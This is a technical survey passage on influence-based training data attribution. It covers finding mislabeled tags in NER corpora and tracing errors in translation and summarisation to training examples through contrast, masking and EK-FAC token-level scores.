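| Corrected, then simulated errors added | 5.9 | 93.7 |

The annotators' errors lowered F1 by 4.2 points, and the simulated errors lowered it by only 0.3. The taggers also began fitting the annotators' errors from the start of training, but with simulated errors they initially learned the correct labels better than the errors. High loss is therefore useful for detecting errors without a pattern, but much less useful for detecting errors that resemble a rule.

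Some of the 4.2 points reflect a disagreement over the labelling rules. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, point out that under the original guidelines a local club named after a city is an organisation, but a national team named after its country is a location. Reiss and colleagues changed the national teams to organisations for consistency, and the corrected labels in *NoiseBench* build on theirs. When Rueda and colleagues compared their corrected test set with that of Reiss and colleagues, they adopted the Reiss label in only 4.86% of the disagreements.

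The same issue affects the planted errors. The list of place names was not limited to cities, so some of the changes probably relabeled national teams back to locations, as the original guidelines require. This does not invalidate the experiment, since those labels still conflict with the rest of the corrected data. But a high opposing score means only that a label conflicts with the validation examples, and somebody still has to decide which is right.

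The soccer result is also partly due to the ten validation documents, which steer the influence methods toward soccer text. Planted soccer errors appear in 2.3% of all 879 training documents but in 19% of the soccer documents. A baseline that ranked only the soccer documents by loss would have the same advantage. The use of soccer validation documents may also explain why influence did slightly worse on the random errors, which were in other documents.

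Another baseline would be to score each document with a tagger that had not trained on it. Since 85 of the 105 soccer documents kept their correct labels, such a tagger might well predict ORG for a club in a faulty document and so expose the error. This would no longer work if most of the soccer documents were wrong. Influence scores would also be less effective then, since well-learned wrong labels score close to zero. Similarly, Sindlinger and colleagues mention that leave-one-out scores can miss effects that only appear when a whole group of examples is removed.

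Whole-example influence probably did well because soccer reports name many clubs. In the CoNLL test set, Rueda and colleagues classify 59 of the 101 sports documents as data reports, which consist of little more than tables of fixtures and results. If a document lists a dozen clubs and half are mislabeled, those labels all push the tagger in the same direction and make up a large share of the document's score. The task was also to find documents, so a method got no extra credit for identifying the exact token.

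### Drug doses in medical abstracts

The fifth experiment is the best evidence for the finer unit. While using segment influence on EBM-NLP, Jain and colleagues noticed that the crowd workers disagreed about drug doses. Some included the dose, such as "25 mg", when they marked an intervention, and others left it out. The medical professionals who labelled the test set left doses out, so the tagger made apparent errors on test doses even though it was following some of its training labels.

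For each test dose that the tagger had wrongly marked as part of an intervention, Jain and colleagues looked at the top supporting and top opposing training examples. A method succeeded if the supporting example contained a dose outside any intervention and the opposing example contained a dose inside one, because seeing both would alert a person to the inconsistent labels. They also applied a stricter test, in which the highest-ranked tokens themselves had to be the conflicting doses.

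| Method | Supporting example shows a dose left out (%) | Opposing example shows a dose included (%) | Both (%) | Both, for the top tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-example influence | 68.7 | 58.3 | 35.4 | – |
| Segment influence | 97.9 | 100 | 97.9 | 85.4 |
| Segment nearest neighbour | 97.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 83.3 |

One test sentence described a blood pressure drug given "at a dosage of 20 mg". Segment influence returned a supporting training sentence whose intervention label excluded a 30 mg dose, and an opposing one whose label included a dose of 2 mg/kg/day. For a similar sentence about aspirin, whole-example influence returned passages about skin bruising and cooling patients during brain surgery, which would not help anyone find the problem.

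The sample was probably 48 test tokens, since all the percentages fit that number. For example, 17, 42 and 47 out of 48 give 35.4%, 87.5% and 97.9%. If so, segment influence succeeded on 30 more tokens than whole-example influence, which is far too many to be a coincidence.

Segment influence would beat nearest neighbours by only five tokens, or by one on the stricter test. Even if it succeeded on every token where nearest neighbours did, two equally good methods would produce a five-to-nil split about 6% of the time. Several doses may also come from the same abstract, which would further weaken the evidence.

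The experiment has no random baseline. Many reports of drug trials mention doses, so a randomly chosen training example might often contain one. Whole-example influence succeeded on the supporting side 68.7% of the time and on the opposing side 58.3% of the time. If these successes were independent, both sides would succeed together about 40% of the time. They did so 35.4% of the time, which is no evidence that the method was detecting the conflict.

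The comparison also has a selection effect, because Jain and colleagues found the dose problem with segment influence and then compared methods on that same problem. Another method might have led them to a different inconsistency, on which segment influence might have done worse. A fairer comparison would use a list of inconsistencies compiled without any of the three methods.

### Why nearest neighbours come close

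Jain and colleagues had to modify the nearest-neighbour search to get these results. The least similar token is its natural counterpart to an opposing example, but that token was never a dose, because almost anything can be least similar to a dose. They therefore searched separately for the most similar token with the same label as the test token and the most similar one with a different label.

Splitting the nearest-neighbour search by label makes it much more like segment influence. The influence score is mainly an error term times a feature term, $-(e\cdot e')(F\cdot F')$, and the nearest-neighbour search uses only the feature term. In the dose experiment, a token has two plausible labels, inside or outside an intervention. The sign of $e\cdot e'$ then depends only on whether the training and test labels agree, so the split supplies the missing sign.

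What remains is the size of $e\cdot e'$, which is larger for training labels that the tagger has not fully learned. Suppose the tagger gives the correct label of a test dose a probability of 0.3, so that the test error vector has entries 0.7 and −0.7. Two training doses have the opposing label:

| Training dose | Probability of its own label | $F\cdot F'$ | $e\cdot e'$ | Influence $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
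| A | 0.9 | 10 | −0.14 | +1.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 8 | −0.70 | +5.6 |

Nearest-neighbour search would return A, whose features are more similar, while segment influence would return B, because deleting its label would have about four times the estimated effect of deleting A's. Both are doses with the conflicting label, so either would reveal the inconsistency. The two methods should differ more when several labels are plausible, or when the tagger already confidently predicts the labels of the most similar tokens.

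The main practical advantage of segment influence is that it finds the opposing examples without the user having to specify which labels to compare. This matters most before anyone suspects a problem. Someone who already suspects the doses can search for them directly, as Jain and colleagues did with a text pattern that matches a number followed by a unit such as "mg".

### Cheaper ways to find tagging errors

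Reiss and colleagues scored labels with taggers that had not seen them. They split the corpus into ten parts and, for each part, trained 17 simple classifiers on the other nine. Training all 170 took a few hours on a four-year-old laptop because the classifiers shared one set of precomputed word features. The classifiers were deliberately weaker than the best available, since a tagger that reproduces the corpus too faithfully also reproduces its mistakes. These classifiers and the outputs of 16 systems from the original 2003 competition together flagged 3,182 labels. Only 27% of these turned out to be wrong, so most of the human effort went into checking correct labels.

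*Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (Wang and Mueller, 2022) compares eleven ways of turning a single tagger's token probabilities into a score for a sentence. It tests them on the real errors in the CoNLL test set, which was not used in training. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the sentences and would be about 0.05 for a random one, because about one sentence in twenty contains an error.

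| Sentence score | BERT, five labels | XLM, five labels | BERT, nine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of any given label | 0.436 | 0.402 | 0.424 |
| Number of labels the tagger disagrees with | 0.342 | 0.341 | 0.319 |
| Average probability of the given labels | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.257 |

Averaging over tokens did worst because it dilutes the score of a single bad token, a problem that taking the worst token's score largely avoids. A fine-grained score can therefore be useful even when it has nothing to do with influence, and part of the improvement from segment influence may come from looking at one token at a time.

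These methods all rely on the tagger disagreeing with the wrong label. Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Token-Level Metrics for Detecting Incorrect Gold Annotations in Named Entity Recognition*, examined what happens when it agrees. They compared 15 scores for individual training labels, most of which add almost no computation to ordinary training. The best ones follow a label through training, for instance by averaging its probability over all epochs. The table gives the highest accuracy any score reached with one setting for all types of noise, on a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises false alarms more than missed errors:

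| Label in the training data | Tagger disagrees with it | Tagger has learned it |
|---|---|---|
| O (not a name) | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| A type of name | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The bottom right cell covers cases like "Manchester" labeled LOC when the tagger has learned to treat club names as places. Merdjanovska and Akbik warn that removing the flagged labels at that level could do more harm than good. On the original CoNLL labels, replacing suspicious labels with the tagger's predictions raised the error rate from 5.5% to 5.7% or 6.3%, depending on which labels they replaced. Retraining improved F1 by at most 0.1 points.

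Results are better when the labels contain more errors, as software-generated labels often do. *DynClean* (2025) similarly tracks labels during training, using data that software labelled by matching words against databases. Removing the suspected errors raised F1 by 3.18% to 8.95%.

Language models now produce many training labels too. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, found that a small tagger trained on a language model's labels repeats its mistakes. On OntoNotes, a corpus with 18 entity types, the tagger scored 65.5 with labels from a language model and 82.0 with human ones. To counter this, they give a label zero weight in the loss if the tagger predicts a different label with confidence below a threshold.

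In a tagger without a CRF, giving a label zero weight is the same as removing a single-token segment, except that the labels are chosen using the tagger's own probabilities instead of an influence score.

The best version of this rule raised average F1 on each data set by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Treating different errors separately was important. On a corpus of diseases and chemicals, a single threshold for all disagreements lowered average F1 from 69.6 to 64.4, while a rule aimed only at missed names raised it to 70.7.

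*Universal NER v2* (2026) suggests that language models can also help check human labels, but they need supervision. On one English data set in that study, a GPT model marked 1,262 entities, compared with the human annotators' 682, apparently because it included many phrases that are not names. In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), models trained on part of the data flag suspicious labels and two student annotators review them, so people still make the final decision.

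Segment influence seems to have had little follow-up, and nobody appears to have independently replicated the five experiments. Ani Nenkova, one of its developers, later worked with Chu, Zhang and colleagues on a different method, described in *Self-Cleaning*, that uses a small set of clean examples to guide the cleaning of a noisy corpus. Merdjanovska and Akbik did not include influence among their 15 scores. It would be most useful to try segment influence on wrong entity labels that a tagger has already learned, because the scores that take little compute do badly on them and influence can use corrected examples, which those scores do not use. It may not work, since the error vector of a well-learned label is close to zero.

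## Whole-example attribution in translation and summarisation, and the use of contrast

Defining which prediction went wrong is harder in translation than in tagging, because a translation can have only one wrong word and a correct version may be worded quite differently. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 tested whole-example influence on translation, summarisation and data-to-text systems. In both, plain TracIn often missed the training examples behind an error, but it usually did much better when the researchers compared the wrong output with a corrected one. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and later results on larger models are less encouraging.

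### Planted errors in a translation system

In *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022) wanted to use influence scores instead of handwritten search patterns to find training sentences that may have caused a bad translation. In commercial translation, when a customer reports a bad translation, an engineer can write such a pattern, delete the sentences it matches and retrain.

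They planted four errors in German–English training data, so that they knew which sentences were to blame. For example, they changed the translation of "August" to "January" in 60% of the sentences that contained it. To save computation, they searched only a subset of the training data for each error:

| Planted error | Sentence pairs searched | Planted errors among them | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
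| August → January | 8,017 | 925 | 9 |
| Deutschland → Italy | 15,360 | 4,891 | 30 |
| Oktober → December | 11,927 | 2,422 | 8 |
| Türkei → New Zealand | 14,963 | 7,417 | 22 |

The small subsets also made the task easier. On average, 28% of the pairs in a subset contained the planted error, so even a random ranking would have a precision of 0.28.

They scored the pairs with TracIn over five checkpoints and scaled the gradients to length 1, because longer translations tend to have larger gradients. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly each one supported the wrong translation, using gradients for the full model. Only 50.3% of the pairs in the top 1% contained the planted error, so about half the pairs an engineer would inspect were irrelevant.

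### Masking and subtracting gradients

One wrong translation was "The film will be filmed here on 25 January", where the German has 25 August. The eight words other than "January" have nothing to do with the month, but they also contribute to the gradient. Lam and colleagues tried two ways to remove their contribution.

**Gradient masking** multiplies each token's loss by a weight $m_t$ of 0 or 1:

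$$L_m=-\sum_t m_t\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

The weights come from comparing the wrong translation with a better one. Tokens that differ get a weight of 1, and the rest get 0. If the better translation is an independent human reference, this mask also keeps many harmless differences in wording. An exact mask keeps only the error, which here is "January". The gradient of the masked loss then replaces the ordinary test gradient, and the ranking proceeds as before.

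**Gradient difference** uses both translations in full. It takes the gradient of the loss on the wrong translation and subtracts the gradient of the loss on the corrected one:

$$g=\nabla L(y_{\text{wrong}})-\nabla L(y_{\text{corrected}}).$$

The contrast is a training pair's score for the wrong translation minus its score for the corrected one, and it equals the dot product of $g$ with the pair's gradient. Every word before the month has the same context in both translations, so its gradient cancels exactly. The gradients for words after the month cancel only in part, because the model predicts those words from different preceding text.

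Subtraction also changes the gradient at the month itself. Suppose the model gives "January" a probability of 0.90, "August" 0.08 and all other words together 0.02. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the raw scores are:

| Loss | January | August | Other words, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "January" alone | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| "August" alone | +0.90 | −0.92 | +0.02 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | 0 |

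The model's probabilities cancel, just as they do when someone replaces a label in a CRF. What remains is the choice between January and August, whereas an exact mask also includes January's competition with every other word. That may be why the difference did better with full-model gradients, as the precision in the top 1% shows:

| Test gradient | Source embeddings | Output layer | Full model |
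|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | 0.846 | 0.720 | 0.503 |
| Human reference | 0.876 | 0.794 | 0.481 |
| Corrected translation | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.531 |
| Wrong translation, masked using the reference | 0.893 | 0.840 | 0.654 |
| Wrong translation, exact mask | 0.957 | 0.910 | 0.862 |
| Corrected translation, exact mask | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.924 |
| Wrong minus reference | 0.930 | 0.856 | 0.584 |
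| Wrong minus corrected | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.987 |

In the rows that use only the reference or the corrected translation, the suspects are the pairs that most oppose it.

How much contrast helps depends heavily on the comparison text. Subtracting the gradient of an independent reference raised full-model precision from 0.503 to only 0.584, while subtracting that of a minimally corrected translation raised it to 0.987. A reference that rephrases the sentence differs from the model's translation in many ways unrelated to the error.

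### The choice of parameters

The table also shows that plain influence depends heavily on which parameters supply the gradient. Lam and colleagues explored this with the sentence pair "Noch kommt Volkswagen glimpflich durch" and "Volkswagen gets off lightly". When they kept the English but replaced the German with unrelated sentences, the average size of the similarity to the original pair was 0.428 in the output layer and 0.004 in the source embeddings (the vectors for German words). When they kept the German and replaced the English, it was 0.021 in the output layer and 0.04 in the source embeddings.

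As in the word-embedding version of TracIn, the source embeddings respond almost only to shared words, here German ones. The output layer responds mainly to shared English words. For the August error, the output layer therefore ranked correct translations of "Januar" as "January" highly, though these are unrelated to the mistake. The source embeddings found pairs with "August" in the German sentence.

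The target embeddings, which represent the English words already produced, did poorly with every method. Their precision in the top 1% never exceeded 0.474. This is probably because an English word enters the model through these embeddings only after the model has predicted it, so they provide little information about why the model chose that word.

The result for the full model also depends on the architecture. The near-perfect figures came from a model with separate vectors, but many translation systems use one shared set for source words, target words and the output layer. In a model of this kind, gradient difference raised precision from 0.502 to only 0.691 using the full model, and from 0.660 to 0.891 using the shared vectors alone.

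### When the whole output is wrong

Lam and colleagues also tested an error that does not involve any particular word. They added 176,004 pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 29.99 to 17.64, and the system began to copy some test sentences instead of translating them. For 40 of these copies, the researchers searched 476,004 training pairs, of which 37% were planted copies. The precision in the top 10% was:

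| Test gradient | Source embeddings | Encoder | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied output | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| Human reference | 0.525 | 0.452 | 0.548 |
| Copied output minus reference | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.949 |

Plain whole-example influence was almost perfect here, and contrast made it worse. Every word of the output is part of the error, so adding up the token gradients strengthens the signal. The copy and the reference also share few words, so the subtraction cancels little. It mainly brings in the gradient of the reference, which identifies the copies poorly on its own.

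Lam and colleagues write that they left out masking because it would mask every token and leave a loss of zero. But they define a mask as keeping the tokens that differ from the reference. Nearly all tokens differ in this case, so masking should give almost the same ranking as the plain score.

The retrieved copies often had no words in common with the test sentence. For a copied headline about a golfer's award, the source embeddings ranked the single word "Binnenmarktanzeiger" (internal market scoreboard) first. A search for particular words would miss such a match. A rule that looks for pairs with identical source and target would find exact copies with far less computation, but someone would have to think of that rule first.

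Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, report a pattern that may explain why unrelated copies have similar gradients. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false or a choice of four letters, and compared the gradients in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. After correction for noise, the cosine similarity was about 0.4 between different tasks with the same type of answer and about zero between different types of answer to the same task. Copying is also a matter of form, but they did not test copying.

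Because the full model did better than the encoder or the source embeddings, Lam and colleagues suggest that the copying mechanism may extend across the whole network. By contrast, *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) finds that in multilingual language models, certain layers stand out as promoting copying, while translation improves slightly in most layers. Both findings may be right, since these models differ from a dedicated translation system.

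### Why no automatic cut-off worked

High precision at the top of a ranking is not enough to clean a data set. For the error that turned Turkey into New Zealand, the top 1% of the ranking contains about 150 pairs, but the subset has 7,417 planted errors. Removing most of these errors requires deciding how far down the ranking to go.

A fixed score cutoff does not work because scores vary too much from one test sentence to the next. With gradient difference on the source embeddings, the highest score for a test sentence averaged 0.399 for the August error and 0.576 for the Germany error. Even among test sentences with the same error, the standard deviation was between 19% and 37% of the mean.

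Lam and colleagues also tried cutting each ranking at the largest gap between neighbouring scores. This would have removed one to three pairs per test sentence on average, because the scores fall steeply at the top and then level off within the first 50. Removing a fixed number or percentage of pairs requires knowing roughly how many bad examples there are, which is unrealistic for a system with billions of training pairs and many kinds of error.

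They do not report retraining after removal. Their precision figures are therefore good evidence that contrast finds planted errors, but they do not measure how much the translations would improve.

Automated curriculum learning avoids the cut-off by adjusting how much different parts of the data are used during training. *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) combines this method with self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, and reports that cleaning data this way can improve machine translation, question answering and text classification. But self-influence detects unusual examples in general, so it cannot trace a particular customer's complaint to the training examples behind it.

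### Contrastive error attribution

The summarisation task was harder because the planted errors were much rarer. Ladhak and colleagues used XSum, a set of about 204,000 news articles with one-sentence summaries. They chose four pairs of places, such as England and China. When an article and its summary both mentioned England, they replaced England with China in the summary with a probability of one half. In one altered summary, China reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup, although the article was about England. Each swap affected between 722 and 2,383 summaries, or about 0.4% to 1.2% of the data.

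They trained BART-base, a small pretrained model, on the altered data. For each swap, they took five generated summaries with the planted error, corrected the name and ranked the whole training set. The table gives the average precision as a percentage:

| Method | England → China | Wales → Scotland | Australia → France | London → Belfast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
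| TracIn | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| BARTScore | 9.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| BM25 | 31.7 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Contrastive error attribution | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 93.2 |

BARTScore stands in here for methods that compare a model's internal representations of texts. TracIn did worse than BM25. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) also found that BM25 beat gradient methods at tracing facts. Contrastive error attribution, the researchers' own three-part method, did far better than all of these.

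The first is the contrast used in the translation study: how strongly a training example supports the wrong summary $\hat y$, minus how strongly it supports the corrected summary $y$. Since many summaries could be correct, Ladhak and colleagues use as $y$ a human edit that stays as close as possible to $\hat y$.

**Gradient steps** replace the gradient dot product. Starting from the trained model, one copy takes a few steps of training on the corrected summaries and another takes the same number on the wrong ones. Call their parameters $\theta^{y}$ and $\theta^{\hat y}$. The score of a training example is the difference in its loss under the two models:

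$$S^c(z)=L(z,\theta^{y})-L(z,\theta^{\hat y}).$$

A training summary with "China" in place of "England" gets a high score because it becomes less likely when the model is trained on the corrections and more likely when it is trained on the errors. An ordinary summary has about the same loss under both resulting models.

For a single small step of size $\eta$, the parameters differ by $\theta^{y}-\theta^{\hat y}=\eta\,[\nabla L(\hat y)-\nabla L(y)]$. To first order, the score is therefore

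$$S^c(z)\approx\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\big[\nabla L(\hat y)-\nabla L(y)\big],$$

which is the gradient difference from the translation study, without the scaling. Taking real steps avoids relying on this approximation. It also avoids computing a gradient for every training example, because each one needs only its loss under the two models.

Ladhak and colleagues then smooth the scores with a distilled classifier. They train a separate network to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring training examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, then use it to rank the data again. The classifier can recognise errors of the same kind even if the scores of individual examples were noisy.

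Ladhak and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on the London–Belfast swap:

| Version | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.4 |
| Without the classifier | 86.5 |
| Without contrast | 17.7 |
| TracIn with contrast and classifier | 86.8 |
| TracIn | 2.1 |

Contrast clearly matters most, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the version without contrast may also lack the classifier. The paper mentions results for gradient steps alone, and 17.7 is the only figure that could fit. The classifier seems to matter more for the Wales–Scotland swap, where average precision was 68.6 without it and 90.3 with it.

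The results without contrast also show that the choice of measure can make a method look much better than it is. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a planted error ranks above a clean example, was 92.7%. But with more than 200,000 clean examples, an average of about 15,000 still ranked above each planted error.

A simple text search could also find the planted errors in both studies. Once someone has corrected "China" to "England", a search for articles that mention England and whose summaries mention China would return every planted example, along with some that were not planted. Contrast is more useful for errors without a fixed wording, which Ladhak and colleagues tested next.

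### Removing the data and retraining

Summaries in the *New York Times* corpus often name the journalist, as in "Peter Marks reviews David Marshall Grant play", even when the article's text does not. Such summaries may be true, but a model trained on them learns to supply names it cannot get from the text. For this article, BART-large credited the review to Ben Brantley instead of Peter Marks.

Ladhak and colleagues took 20 generated summaries with invented names and edited the names out. They used the original and edited versions to rank the training data, removed the suspected examples and retrained. An automatic name tagger then counted the summaries containing names that were not in the article. As an upper bound, they used the same tagger to remove every training summary with such a name. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the human-written summaries.

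| Method | Examples removed | Summaries with invented names (%) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05 | 44.54 |
| Name tagger | 23,000 | 7.14 | 44.94 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81 | 43.67 |
| BARTScore | 50,000 | 14.27 | 43.11 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86 | 41.16 |
| Contrastive error attribution | 20,000 | 11.90 | 43.82 |
| Contrastive error attribution | 50,000 | 5.24 | 42.51 |

This is stronger evidence than a ranking of planted errors, because the errors are real and the retrained model makes fewer of them. After the cleaning, the model summarised the article above as a review of the play, without naming a reviewer.

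The method is much less precise on real errors, however. Its average precision for finding training summaries with unsupported names was 44.7%, compared with 17.8% for a random ranking and 21.0% for TracIn. Judging by the random figure, the training set has about 130,000 examples, so removing 50,000 would delete nearly two fifths of the data. The tagger found no errors in more than half of the deleted examples. It misses some names, such as those of the reviewers Joanne Starkey and Jon Pareles, so the true precision may be higher.

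The tagger did better than contrast when about the same number of examples were removed, but it was designed specifically for this error, and contrast needed only 20 edited summaries.

A third test used E2E, a data set for turning structured records about restaurants into descriptions. Many of its descriptions omit a fact from the record or add one. With five corrected outputs, contrastive error attribution lowered the rate of such errors from 6.08% to 2.76%. TracIn lowered it to 5.08%, and removing everything that handwritten rules would have corrected lowered it to 1.43%. BLEU rose slightly. The two methods' rankings were closer in quality, with an average precision of 71.6% for contrast and 65.8% for TracIn.

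### Results on larger models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, repeated the four XSum swaps on chat models with seven billion parameters. Contrastive error attribution had an area under the ROC curve of 57% to 72%, compared with 69% to 78% for BM25. Ladhak and colleagues had reported 98% to 100% for contrastive error attribution. Wu and colleagues used different models and only 1,000 examples per swap, so the reason for the drop is uncertain.

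They attribute it partly to what a large model learned before fine-tuning. An article about English football may score highly because the model already associated its words with those in the test article, whether or not the summary contains a planted error. To correct for this, they also compute the influence score in the original model and subtract it from the fine-tuned model's score. They also average the scores over checkpoints and keep the contrast between wrong and corrected outputs.

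The combination reached between 82% and 94%. For the England–China swap on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, removing the subtraction lowered the result from 93.5% to 67.9%, and removing the averaging lowered it to 84.8%. Contrast alone is therefore not always enough for a large pretrained model. Every version tested in the ablation used contrast, so the results do not show how much contrast still adds.

Contrast can also make a search too narrow. Sindlinger and colleagues applied it to BM25 by subtracting a text's score for the wrong sentence from its score for the correct one. For "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", this leaves little more than a search for "himself". BM25 with contrast found relevant sentences 100% of the time, while the gradient methods reached at most 30%, but any sentence containing a reflexive pronoun counted as relevant. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany",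 the subtraction removes "Paris" from the search, and BM25 did better without the subtraction.

### Working without a corrected output

Masking and contrast both need a better output to compare with the original. The summarisation tests needed only five to twenty edits, and a translator can easily correct a sentence that a customer has complained about. But Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a minimal pair is usually unavailable outside a controlled test. An open-ended answer or a story may have no obvious correction.

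Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also use gradient steps but need only the model's own output. They train one copy of the model for ten steps to make the output more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

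In a test on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, one further training step on the ten texts the method ranked highest changed the probability of a generated sentence by an average of 78%, compared with 57% for BM25 and 9% for random texts. A second test used a model trained on literary texts. Retraining it without the highest-ranked passages raised the loss on generated sentences more than removing the passages ranked highest by competing methods, but this test covered only four sentences.

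Because the score is an absolute value, it cannot distinguish supporting texts from opposing ones. It also covers the whole output, so it does not isolate a single wrong name. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a correction in a different way, by using a loss that compares a token's probability with the combined probability of all the alternatives.

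### The training example remains whole

Masking and contrast change only the test side of the score. In terms of the double sum over training tokens $s$ and test tokens $t$, a mask gives

$$I_m(z,z')=\sum_t m_t\sum_s I_{st}.$$

The inner sum still runs over every token of the training text, right or wrong.

This seems to do little harm when the training outputs are single sentences. When the test gradient concerns only the choice between January and August, most words in a training sentence have almost no effect on that choice, so narrowing the test side also reduces much of the noise from the training side. A long document has many more such words, and their small effects can add up.

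Removal also deletes the whole example, whereas correcting the month would keep the rest. As with replaced labels, the difference between the influences of the original and corrected versions estimates the effect of the correction. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies this method to rewritten responses in a language model's fine-tuning data.

Both versions must be scored with the same parameters and Hessian. A model retrained on the rewritten responses has a different Hessian and different gradients, so comparing its scores with the original model's would mix the effect of the rewriting with the effect of these changes.

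## How token-level scores are computed for language models

Segment influence does not carry over directly to language models because it relies on the conditional loss of a label given the labels on both sides. This loss can also be defined for generated text, but Jain and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible to compute with a large vocabulary.

### The cost of conditioning on later text

Let $y_{<t}$ be the tokens before token $t$ and $y_{>t}$ the tokens after it. The probability of $y_t$ given all the others is

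$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t},y_{>t})=\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,p(y_{>t}\mid y_{<t},y_t)}{\sum_{v}p(v\mid y_{<t})\,p(y_{>t}\mid y_{<t},v)}.$$

The sum runs over every word or word piece $v$ in the vocabulary. In a language model, only the probability of the earlier tokens cancels, because the probability of the whole continuation depends on $v$. More cancels in a linear-chain CRF, where a label interacts only with its two neighbours and all terms further away drop out.

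With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the model has to rescore the continuation 150,000 times to compute the conditional loss of one token. If 256 tokens follow, that takes 38.4 million token predictions. Doing this for every token in a 512-token text takes 19.6 billion predictions, compared with 512 for the ordinary training loss. A two-token segment requires even more rescoring than a single token because it has 22.5 billion possible fillings.

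A left-to-right language model assigns each token $y_t$ the loss $\ell_t=-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$. One pass through the text computes all of these losses, and they add up to the full training loss. Giving one loss zero weight removes its token as a target but keeps it as context for later tokens.

A token's left-to-right loss can differ a lot from its loss conditioned on the later tokens as well. Suppose that after "She moved to", a model gives "New" a probability of 0.02 and then gives "York" 0.6. The left-to-right loss on "New" is 3.91. If all other first words followed by "York" have a total probability of 0.0005, then "New" has a probability of 0.96 given that "York" comes next, and its conditional loss is only 0.04. The training loss includes the left-to-right loss, so that is the one to use for estimating what would happen if the model did not train on that target.

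### Splitting the gradient by position

The usual token score comes from the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, uses the same weight matrices at every position in a text. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $a_t$ at position $t$ by a matrix $W$ to give the output $h_t=Wa_t$. A change in $W$ therefore affects the output at every position, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

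$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t}\delta_t\,a_t^\top,\qquad \delta_t=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}.$$

The output gradient $\delta_t$ measures how the loss on the text changes with the layer's output at position $t$. Each term is an output gradient times an input activation, much like the error vector times the feature vector in a tagger's last layer.

Since influence is linear in the training gradient, it splits in the same way. Let $q_\ell$ be the gradient of the test loss for layer $\ell$, $\hat G_\ell$ an approximate Hessian for that layer and $\lambda$ the damping constant. Then

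$$I(z,z')\approx\sum_t I_t,\qquad I_t=-\sum_\ell q_\ell^\top(\hat G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\operatorname{vec}\!\big(\delta_{\ell,t}\,a_{\ell,t}^\top\big),$$

where vec writes the matrix out as one long vector. The scores $I_t$ add up to the influence of the whole text.

The model predicts each token at the position of the token before it, so the scores appear one token early. If a training text contains "President George Washington" and the prediction of "George" matters, the high score falls on "President". Grosse and colleagues also found the signs of individual scores hard to interpret, and they use the scores mainly to find which phrase or sentence in a long text matters.

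### EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation

The formula needs a Hessian for each layer that software can store and invert. Grosse and colleagues use eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, a relative of the Hessian that never has negative curvature, in three steps:

1. It treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer.
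2. It replaces each block with a product of two much smaller matrices. One, $A$, holds the average products of the layer's inputs, and the other, $S$, those of its output gradients.
3. It finds the main directions of $A$ and $S$, then measures the average squared gradient along each combination of the two.

The third step corrects the estimate by replacing a product of averages with the average of the actual products. Suppose that along one combination, the squared input and the squared output gradient are 4 and 1 in one sample, and 1 and 4 in another. Without the correction, the method multiplies the averages and gets $2.5\times2.5=6.25$. EK-FAC instead stores 4, the average of the two products. The correction also helps with long texts because it uses gradients summed over all positions, while the second step treats the tokens as independent.

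A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million parameters, and its full block would have $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries. EK-FAC stores 352 million numbers for it, or 5.25 per parameter. To fit a model with 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues also split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each, which halves the memory those matrices need. They report that EK-FAC is about as accurate as the iterative method LiSSA and takes at most a tenth of the time. They applied EK-FAC only to the layers that process each position separately and left out the attention layers, which move information between positions.

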